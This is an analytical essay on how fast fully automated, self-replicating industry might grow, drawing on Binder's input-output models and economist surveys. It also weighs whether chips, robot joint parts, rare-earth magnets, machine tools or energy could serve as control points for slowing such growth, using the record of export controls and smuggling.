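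Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 1.5 years, the next three take nine months, and so on. The total time approaches six years:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6

The pattern must break down at some point, because otherwise production would become infinite within six years. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, partly because some animals breed that fast. Rat populations, for example, can double in about six weeks.

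The early part of this argument is more convincing than the later part. A few doublings would probably bring real savings, as they have in other industries. But learning curves describe costs, and lower costs don't necessarily mean shorter build times. If a factory still takes six months to build, cheaper robots can shorten the doubling time only so far. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that growth would slow if some other essential equipment got cheaper more slowly than robots and nothing could replace it.

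### Essential inputs that the tables hide

Chips are the obvious candidate for such a bottleneck. An input-output table measures them in dollars, as part of a sector that may include many other products. If most of the sector can expand quickly but one essential product can't, the table shows only the sector's average. As with vitamin parts, that product could hold back the whole economy, however little it costs.

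Binder replies that chips account for a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions, and that the economy could make up for long production times by building more chip plants. He concedes that a chip bottleneck might be "hidden within a larger sector" and that he hasn't investigated this in detail.

The reply works if money can buy faster expansion. An economy that doubled every year could afford to build ten times as many chip plants, but the money would not help if the plants needed a machine that only one company could make, or skills that took years to acquire, unless AI could learn to make the machine or supply the skills. More detailed industry tables wouldn't settle this, because no table is fine enough to show a single irreplaceable machine. Greater detail actually raises Binder's growth rate for the United States, from 0.54 with 45 sectors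 to 0.61 with 398, because it separates fast-growing activities from slow ones.

Binder also assumes a closed economy. The United States imports many of its machines and components, so this in effect means assuming that the country could make them itself with the methods of its existing industries.

### The wrong mix of machines

The growth rates in Binder's table are for an economy that already has the best mix of industries. The United States is far from that mix, because machinery makes up only about 1% of its output. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition, assuming that people's consumption doesn't fall and that a planner always invests in whatever brings the fastest long-term growth.

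Machinery and metal production double within months in this model. Electricity and other utilities take much longer because they are already large and need a lot of equipment to expand. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. If plants run as they do now, utilities first double after 4.3 years, then again after another 1.9 years and a third time after another 1.5. Running plants day and night cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years. If new equipment also takes half a year to come into use and half of output goes to consumption, the first doubling is back to 4.3 years.

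In the model, dismantling existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and a house is little use for building a factory. A small initial investment is enough to start the process, since the automated part of the economy grows exponentially. In a simplified version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if 13% of national output goes into automated industry, and in about twelve years if only 0.1% does.

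This objection matters more for the first few years than for the long-run rate. The transition would probably be slower than in the model, because no planner would know in advance which sectors to expand. Companies would build some of the wrong factories, and the first automated factories would probably take longer to build than later ones. However, businesses might have already automated much of their work before AI could do everything.

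### Tasks that people still have to do

Even if AI can do almost every task, the tasks it can't do may limit how much gets produced. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these tasks "weak links" and models tasks as complements, so doing much more of one can't make up for too little of another. For example, builders with unlimited bricks but no electricians can't finish a house.

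Jones and Tonetti use the model to explain American growth since 1950. They find that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks that year, the private sector would have lost 87% of its subsequent productivity growth, even with machines continuing to improve. If automation continues in its historical pattern, the model's growth rate reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that limit output. The historical estimates depend on asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses automated and when, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

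Binder answers that production could keep growing for a time even if a few tasks still required people. If people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. If production doubled every year, this would take a little over four years. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

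The calculation of twentyfold growth assumes that the freed workers can do the job. A former accountant can't repair a chip-making machine without years of training. If only 1% of workers had the right skills and they were already fully employed, production would stop growing much earlier.

Much of the disagreement depends on what is supposed to grow. Jones and Tonetti model the private economy, which includes many services that people may provide for a long time, but Binder's industries don't need childcare or restaurants to build more machines. The weak links for replication are in the factories, mines and power stations, where people still have to handle faults that robots can't.

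### Why most economists expect much slower growth

Few economists expect anything like a yearly doubling. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Even in the survey's "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of 3.5%, which would double the economy in 20 years.

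In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the 69 economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 under this scenario was 1% to 7%. They expected modest growth because businesses take decades to adopt new technologies, power stations and factories take years to build, energy and chips may run short, and no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%.

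Binder argues that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. This doesn't quite fit the survey by Karger and colleagues, whose rapid scenario comes close to stipulating that AI could do the work. Experts in the survey disagreed more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. But the researchers also told respondents that regulation or social norms might delay the use of AI, so some economists may have been forecasting an economy that could automate fully but hadn't.

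Part of the gap may arise because the economists forecast GDP while Binder calculates physical output, a distinction that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also makes. If goods that account for 10% of spending double in a year, they add about ten percentage points to GDP growth. If they become so cheap that they account for only 2%, the next doubling adds about two. However, GDP also counts investment, and Binder's economy mostly makes new machines and buildings, so a yearly doubling of physical output would be hard to reconcile with GDP growth of 3.5%.

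Another possible explanation is that respondents stayed too close to the historical data the survey showed them. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that the researchers suggested this. Forecasters who rely on past growth rates will usually be right, but those rates come from economies that could not manufacture workers.

Binder's calculation partly answers the economists' worries about energy and building times, since it includes both and still gives doubling times of a few years at most. Slow adoption is harder to dismiss. Binder expects it to delay growth by only a few years, because the profits from automation would be so large and anyone who held back would fall behind. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how companies and governments would behave, and nothing in the input-output tables supports it. Vasco Grilo, who reposted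 Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on an online forum, commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

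## What makes a bottleneck a control point, and the case of computer chips

If automated industry began to double every year or two, people who wanted to slow it down would have to withhold something it could not grow without. Not every bottleneck would do. A "control point" is an input or step that replication needs and that someone outside can watch and withhold. It has to pass five tests:

- Replicating factories cannot do without it.
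- Nothing else can replace it.
- Few suppliers make it.
- Outsiders can see it move and count it.
- A cut-off takes effect before stocks or new suppliers can make up for it.

Many factories can't run without water, for example, but water has too many sources for anyone to withhold it. A special alloy with only one maker would also be a poor control point if every factory already had a twenty-year supply.

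Computer chips are the most discussed candidate for a control point. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governments could regulate AI through its chips, because large AI systems need thousands of them in data centres that use a lot of power and are therefore hard to hide. Sellers can withhold chips, but it is much harder to keep people from getting data, algorithms or trained models. Computing power is also easy to measure, and a few companies dominate several steps in making the chips. These are good reasons to think governments could ration new chips. Whether rationing would slow a replicating industry also depends on how many chips it needs and how many it already has.

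### Why a small share of cost tells us little

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, data centres account for only about 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy. If the price of computing doubled, total costs would rise by about half a per cent, so computing could hold such an economy back only if factories couldn't buy as much of it as they wanted.

A shortage is different in Binder's model, where AI does all the work and each industry needs a fixed amount of computing for every dollar of output. If every chip were busy and half of them disappeared, output would fall by roughly half, not by 0.25%, until someone found more chips or a way to manage with fewer. Computing's share of cost measures how much the economy spends on it, which can be very little even when all production depends on it.

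Chips already have this kind of importance in the economy. Insurance Journal (2026) published a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world GDP. One of the main effects would be the loss of logic chips, which process information. A war would do other damage too, but the estimated loss is still far out of proportion to worldwide chip sales, which were less than 1% of GDP in 2025.

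A control is also harder to enforce when the controlled item is a small share of a buyer's costs, because the buyer can afford to pay smugglers. Binder's $425,000 server replaces about 130 workers, who would cost $9.1 million a year at $70,000 each, so it pays for itself in 17 days. At twice the price on the black market, it would still pay for itself in about five weeks.

### How chips are made

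Making an AI chip depends on several specialised companies. Nvidia, the leading designer, has no chip factories and relies mainly on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its chips. TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025. It prints the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data very quickly. In 2025 three companies made nearly all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A packaging plant then joins the processor and the memory on one base. TSMC does much of this work as well.

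Replacing any of these suppliers would take years. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips and could buy the machines. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, points out that producers can't switch on a $30 billion factory when imports stop. It calculates that a major disruption of trade with Taiwan, which makes 44.2% of the logic chips that the United States imports, would raise the price American producers pay by 59%. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which government officials and industry representatives found that there were generally no good short-term responses to such a disruption.

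ASML would be even harder to replace. It delivered its first prototype EUV machines in 2006, but phones with EUV-made chips did not go on sale until 2019. A competitor today would know that the method works, and capable AI might speed up the engineering. But even a delay of a few years matters much more in a fast-growing economy. Four years of growth at 2.5% a year adds about 10% to output, while four years of yearly doubling multiplies it by 16.

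A robot needs chips in its motor controllers, sensors and power supplies even if its AI runs in a distant data centre, so these chips are as necessary as AI chips. But they would be harder to cut off, because manufacturers make most of them with older methods and there are many more suppliers. China is adding capacity so quickly that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that the United States may soon depend on Chinese chips for many kinds of electronic devices. The case for chips as a control point is therefore about AI chips.

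### How much computing a factory needs

No existing AI can do all the jobs in a factory, so nobody can measure how much computing power those jobs would take. Binder starts from an estimate that 1 petaflop per second (a million billion calculations a second) is enough to match a human brain. People work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one worker takes an average of 0.23 petaflops per second. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips provides about 30 petaflops per second.

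A factory with 1,000 jobs would then need eight servers, or about 60 chips. If all the work were physical, it would also need about 250 robots, since each can work four times as many hours as a person. The robots' AI would run in a data centre, so cutting off access to a few racks could stop the factory, unless the owner had a backup.

The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, however. The factory would need about 6,000 chips if the true requirement is 100 times higher than Binder's central figure, but only one if it is 100 times lower.

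Whether a cut-off would take effect in time depends largely on how much computing AI needs to do a person's job, which is uncertain. Researchers often measure computing in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives figures that imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At Binder's central estimate, each could do the work of about 16 people, so together they could replace some 350 million workers, about a tenth of the world's workforce. If the jobs needed 100 times as much computing, the same chips could replace only 3.5 million.

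In the central case, a complete halt to chip production would not limit automated industry until it was very large, provided its owners could take over chips that now do other work. In the high case, the industry would run short of chips almost immediately. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The longer governments wait to impose a cut-off, the larger the stock that factories can draw on.

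Factories probably would not need the latest AI chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that companies have kept using earlier generations of chips to train leading AI systems for about four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's previous generation, which includes the H100 and the H200.

Older chips use more electricity and space for the same work, but an automated factory could usually afford this because computing is a small part of its costs. Speed might be a bigger problem. A robot has to react at once when a part slips, and an older chip may not run a large AI model fast enough.

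### The American export controls

Nobody has yet tried to contain self-replicating factories by withholding chips, so the best evidence on how well a government can withhold them comes from American efforts to keep advanced AI chips from China.

The earliest controls covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies, such as the Chinese company Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in general, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell. China imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States began requiring licences for it in April 2025. The United States relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the H20.

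The policy has changed direction several times since. The government allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, published its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. Another rule, from January 2025, would have set up licensing for advanced chips worldwide. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026. The chip controls have not gone two years without a change, and controls meant to contain automated industry might have to last for decades.

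China has nevertheless ended up with much less computing than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and finds that their share has fallen over time. The controls are probably part of the reason, but American companies have also spent far more on data centres, so the figures do not show how large China's share would have been without the controls.

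### Smuggling

In *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of the country's total computing.

The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as having left legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts the total for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by how much each sells. Their medians, about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, agree fairly well, but both methods depend on a guess about how much smuggling remains hidden. For the first, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of it, a guess based partly on detection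 rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Customs records support the general picture. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate from their own data on the chip industry that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At Binder's figure of 12 kilowatts per eight-chip server, this would be about a million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation that investigates illicit trade, used individual shipping records to trace 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but these were worth only about $13.4 million in total.

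Chips can be hard to count after they are sold, as happened with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia said it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had found substantially all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

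In another case, a warning sign was visible without an audit. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald calculates that they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. An inspector who compared the order with that capacity could have asked where the servers were going.

Chips therefore pass the visibility test when they leave the factory, because a handful of companies know how many they have made. They are much harder to trace after a few resales. US senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Tracking could make resold chips easier to trace if owners could not remove the trackers or make them give false readings, but it would do little about the chips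 already in circulation.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could also use restricted chips without importing them, for example by renting them in a Malaysian data centre and sending its work over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that this was generally legal because BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and had reaffirmed this in 2014.

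The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, called it illogical to restrict chip sales while letting the same customers use the chips remotely. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing.

A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, according to BIS (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main provisions. Suppliers need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia,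 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The limit is low for a company training a leading AI model, which takes many thousands of chips, but high for a factory owner, because 760 chips could do the work of about 12,000 people at Binder's central estimate.

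The rule seems to have had an immediate effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. But Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones.

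Renting out chips makes an automated industry easier to contain than selling them, because the company that owns the data centre can cut off a customer within minutes, while a government can't easily recall a chip that has reached its buyer. The new rule pushes customers away from suppliers who could cut them off. That makes sense if the aim is to deny China computing altogether, but for slowing or stopping automated factories, it might be better to ban chip sales to their owners and let them rent from providers who must identify their customers.

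### China's own chips

China has responded to the controls by making more of its own AI chips, mostly through Huawei. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could drop to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

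China's difficulties show that controlling several steps in the chain works better than controlling only the finished chip. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that the American controls cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips. The equipment is harder to smuggle in useful quantities. An AI chip fits in a suitcase, but an EUV machine is the size of a bus and needs the maker's engineers to install and maintain it.

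But output can rise even as share falls. If Nvidia's production grew 2.5-fold a year, 1% of it in 2028 would still be more than 50% larger than 4% of it in 2026. Shares matter in a race to build the most capable AI, because the side with more chips can train larger models, but a factory needs only enough chips to run. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. At 16 workers per chip, these could do the work of about 32 million people. The export controls may therefore keep China behind in AI and still leave it with plenty of computing for factories, once it has AI capable of running them.

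### What a cut-off would leave running

A factory's existing chips will keep working after new supplies are cut off. If an automated industry used 5% of its owner's chips and doubled every year, the owner could keep it growing for more than four years by moving chips from other work. After that, the industry would stop growing for lack of computing but could still operate. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year without being replaced, half would still work after six and a half years. Someone would have to shut down the data centres to stop the factories sooner.

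The computing needed for a given task is also falling, partly because hardware is improving. Epoch AI reports in *AI chips* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did almost 1.8 times as much. A cut-off would stop these hardware gains, because they come with new chips that have faster memory and connections.

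Better software can also make old chips more productive. If software improvements halved the computing needed for each job every year, a fixed stock of chips could keep up with an industry that doubled every year. Developing better software also takes computing, so a shortage might slow the improvement, but the owner would have a strong reason to prioritize that work. A limit on chips would probably hold the industry back for years rather than decades, and how long would depend on how efficient AI had become before the cut-off.

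The United States is best placed to impose the limit because it has the most influence over the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If these companies or their customers were the first to build self-expanding industry, export controls would slow only their rivals. The US government would have to restrict its own companies, and it could then lose the lead that the controls are supposed to protect.

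Governments have other interests to weigh, even when restricting exports to a rival. ABC News reports that President Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary might have delayed restrictions on exports to Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as caught between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls firmly, and predicts a middle course.

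Other countries could in principle restrain the United States, but none controls enough of the supply chain to ration chips without American cooperation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan's suppliers. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials and has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. However, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip shortage as the United States, so it would risk a great deal by disrupting the supply. The Netherlands could refuse to export EUV machines, but ASML makes their light sources in San Diego.

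## Machine parts, machine tools, energy and ore as control points

An automated factory with plenty of chips can still stop for lack of motors, machine tools, electricity or metal ore. A few companies dominate the supply of some of these, as with advanced chips. Others, such as ore, come from all over the world but are too bulky to hide.

### Robot joints

An electric motor spins fast with little force, but a robot's elbow has to turn slowly and push hard. A gear reducer slows the motor's rotation and increases its force. Robots mostly use light harmonic reducers in their arms and fingers, and sturdier rotary vector (RV) reducers in their hips and shoulders. Where a joint needs a straight push, a planetary roller screw converts the motor's rotation into motion along a line. Bearings let all these parts turn with little friction.

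Harmonic reducers look like the most promising control point of the four. *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* (Cheung, 2025) reports that a humanoid robot usually contains 20 to 30 precision reducers, not all of them harmonic. It also reports that one Japanese company, Harmonic Drive Systems, held around 85% of the world market for harmonic reducers in 2023, which is probably too high. The same paper gives a Chinese rival, Leaderdrive, 15% of the world market that year, which leaves nothing for several smaller makers, and puts Harmonic Drive's share in China at only 38% in 2022. China installs about half of the world's new industrial robots, so the company's world share could hardly exceed 70% even if it had no competitors elsewhere.

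Present capacity to make reducers is small compared with what a replicating industry would need. The Body Problem's *Sinew*, an article on robot supply chains, reports that one Harmonic Drive plant could make 220,000 reducers a month in 2022. At 25 per robot, that is enough for about 100,000 humanoids a year. Binder projects that an automating economy would make tens of millions of robots a year within a few years, and every 10 million would need almost a hundred times that plant's yearly output. If the existing makers refused to expand, they could hold back early growth.

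Roller screws are scarce too. They account for about 20% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to the industry site Humanoid.guide (2026), which expects a shortage of thread-grinding capacity to limit production until 2027 or 2028. Bearings have more suppliers. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts 40% of precision-bearing capacity in China, 25% in Japan and 20% in Germany.

The Second World War severely tested bearings as a control point. In 1943 American bombers twice attacked the factories at Schweinfurt, which made a large share of Germany's ball bearings. German industry used up its stocks, moved production elsewhere, bought bearings from Sweden and redesigned machines to need fewer of them. After the war, the official American survey of the bombing found no measurable effect on essential war production.

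Robot makers are already looking for alternatives to harmonic reducers. Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, a patent analysis, finds that the American company Figure AI has filed seven patents on cycloidal reducers, which use a lobed disc rolling inside a ring of pins. An automated factory could also use robots with fewer joints. Binder points out that robots don't have to look like people, and that a tool can be mounted directly on an arm instead of held in a hand. Using wheels instead of legs would eliminate the hip and knee joints.

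Parts for robot joints are also hard to track. CSET's *RFI Response*, a submission to the US government by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that nearly all the suppliers also serve other industries, such as cars and aerospace, and that robots have no standard list of parts. An inspector who saw a crate of bearings leave a factory could not tell whether they would go into robots or truck gearboxes.

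On the other hand, joint parts wear out. If a reducer lasts 20,000 hours, a robot that works around the clock needs a new set of reducers every 2.3 years. Owners could delay the need for new parts by running their robots less or taking parts from broken ones.

### Rare-earth magnets

The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium, one of the 17 metals called rare earths. Motors built with these magnets can be small and light for their power, which matters most in a robot's arms and hands. Magnets that have to work at high temperatures usually also contain a little dysprosium or terbium.

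Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but separating them can take hundreds of chemical steps. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that China does about 91% of the world's rare earth separation and metal production and makes about 94% of the main type of neodymium magnet. This is more concentrated than most steps of chipmaking.

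In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Batteries International's *EV production facing dead end as China tightens rare earths grip* (2025) reports that magnet exports fell by 51% from March to April and that China approved only about a quarter of car suppliers' licence applications. By May, Ford had stopped production at its Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki soon stopped making some models, according to Fortune (2025). Carmakers ran short within weeks because they held small stocks.

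The shortage of magnets was also brief. China issued more licences, and its magnet exports to the United States had returned to their 2024 average by July. Sanderson finds that China exported slightly more magnets in 2025 than in 2024, while Metalnomist's *China’s rare earth magnet exports slip in 2025 as controls tighten* (2026) gives a fall of 1.3%, to 57,390 tons. Exports of the controlled materials themselves fell much further, and those of dysprosium oxide dropped to zero in May. In effect, China kept selling finished magnets while making it harder for other countries to make their own.

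China announced much wider controls in October 2025. They would have required a Chinese licence for some sales between other countries if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of the product's value. China suspended these rules after talks with the United States. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the licensing rules of April 2025 were still in force at the start of December 2026.

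China has also aimed controls at particular buyers. In January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of goods that could strengthen Japan's military, and a month later it named 20 Japanese organisations that could no longer receive them. S&P Global reports that China tightened restrictions on ten American companies in June.

**Stockpiles.** The buyers of 2025 had not prepared for a cut-off, but an owner who expected one could stockpile magnets cheaply. If each robot needs 2 kg of magnets, a million robots would need 2,000 tons. At the average export price that Metalnomist gives, about $48 per kilogram, this stock would cost about $96 million, or somewhat more for heat-resistant grades. It would last for more than six years if production started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled every year.

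**Other motors.** An induction motor uses copper coils instead of magnets. It is usually heavier for the same power, which matters little in a pump or a lathe but a lot in a robot's wrist. A factory could therefore save its magnets for the joints that need them most. Evidence Engineering finds that appliance makers such as Gree, LG and Midea hold most of the patents on motors without rare earths. Chinese magnet makers are also using less dysprosium and terbium.

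**New suppliers.** Companies have announced plans for up to 50,000 tons a year of American magnet capacity by 2030, according to Sanderson. The United States imports about 3,000 tons a year, so even a tenth of that capacity would cover its present needs. Finding new suppliers of heavier rare earths, such as dysprosium, will take longer. A consultant quoted by S&P Global expects shortages outside China to continue through 2027. China briefly cut off Japan's supply of rare earths in 2010. Japan has been looking for other suppliers since then, but it still bought about 76% of its rare earths from China in January 2026.

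China's own supply is also vulnerable, because the country relies on Myanmar for much of its heavy rare earths. In late 2024 a rebel army captured the main mining area there and imposed a 20% levy on exports. Shipments to China in March 2025 were 89% lower than a year earlier, but they recovered quickly once the two sides began to talk.

Licensing gives officials information even when they grant every licence. Chinese officials ask foreign companies in detail who will use the magnets and for what, so they might notice a factory whose orders doubled every year. They would be less likely to notice someone taking magnets out of imported washing machines. Magnet controls could restrain every country except China, which is the largest maker of robots and so the best placed to build them.

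### Machine tools

Machine tools cut and grind the parts of other machines, including reducers and bearings, so they are useful to control even when a country can make those parts itself. Chinese factories produce more than 80% of the RV reducers China needs, according to a Chinese manufacturer's chief scientist cited by Cheung, but they import around 90% of the equipment for making them, mostly from Japan.

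Several countries make good machine tools, most of them American allies. The main suppliers of grinding machines to the United States are Germany, Taiwan, Japan and Sweden. The Body Problem reports that Fanuc and Mitsubishi of Japan and Siemens of Germany hold 69% of China's market for computer numerical control (CNC), which guides a tool along a programmed path.

This know-how takes a long time to acquire. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025) assesses the industrial plan that China launched in 2015. China met most of its main targets in about half of the sectors, such as electric cars and ships. It fell short where a few foreign companies dominated the market, new entrants needed heavy upfront investment and established firms guarded specialised knowledge. For example, China aimed to supply half of its own market for chipmaking equipment by 2020 but had reached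 only 16% in 2024.

China is catching up in ordinary machine tools. ITA's *Machinery & Automotive* (2025), a newsletter from Italy's trade agency, reports that China's machine-tool imports fell by almost a third in the first ten months of 2025, to about $5.1 billion, while its exports rose to $13.1 billion. Russia, India and Vietnam are major buyers of Chinese grinding machines. If Japan and Germany cut off supplies, a factory could therefore still get machine tools, but they would be worse.

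Governments have restricted exports of the most accurate machine tools since the Cold War. Today 42 countries, not including China, belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement whose shared list covers machine tools by accuracy and by how many axes they can move along at once.

The best-known evasion of such controls took place between 1982 and 1984, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine delivered milling machines for ship propellers to a Leningrad shipyard, with computer controls from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Japan belonged to CoCom, a committee through which Western countries and their allies limited technology sales to the Soviet Union. CoCom's rules barred the sale because the machines could move along nine axes, so the exporters described them as a simpler model.

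CoCom learned of the sale at the end of 1985 from a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. The chairman and president of the parent company, Toshiba, resigned in 1987. A Japanese court gave two Toshiba Machine managers suspended prison sentences, and the United States banned the company's products for three years. By then the Soviet shipyard had been using the machines for several years, and it kept them.

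These were very large machines that needed foreign engineers to install them, yet the authorities discovered the sale only because someone informed on the exporters. Some makers now fit sensors that lock a machine if its owner moves it without permission. This could help keep new tools in approved factories, but many older machines lack these sensors, and a well-maintained machine tool can work for decades.

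A cut-off would therefore slow growth long before it reduced existing production. It would also stop working once a factory could make its own machine tools, especially since engineers can make tools more accurate than the machines that produced them.

### Energy payback times

The payback time of a power station is the time it takes to generate as much energy as it took to build, including the energy used to make its steel, concrete and copper. Other industries have payback times too. A steel industry's is the time it takes to make as much steel as is needed, directly and indirectly, to build another of the same size.

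The payback time sets a limit on growth:

growth rate ≤ 1 / payback time

For example, today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. If an economy got all its energy this way and used all of it to build more solar farms, it could grow by at most 100% per year, compounded continuously, doubling in about eight months. In practice it would grow more slowly, because it would also need energy for everything else.

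Binder calculates payback times for an economy in which robots do all the work and factories run day and night. The table shows some of the results, converted to days, for today's mix of energy sources and for an economy that runs on solar electricity.

| Industry | Payback with today's energy | Payback with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
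| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Binder concludes that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology, though this is much clearer for the solar economy than for the present one. With today's energy sources, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, at 41 days, but machine tools are not far behind at 29 days. Making energy free would only shorten the economy's doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. In the solar economy, electricity takes about 20 times as long as machine tools to pay back, which alone makes the doubling time at least 13 months. Including the needs of all the other industries raises it to about 17 months.

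Better technology could remove much of this limit. Binder has designed a solar panel that is little more than a sheet of plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would roll it out on the ground and replace it after a year. Current panels are much heavier because they must survive outdoors for decades. With simple iron batteries and a 1,000 km power line, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Binder estimates that the system could double in 16 days, including the panel factories and construction time.

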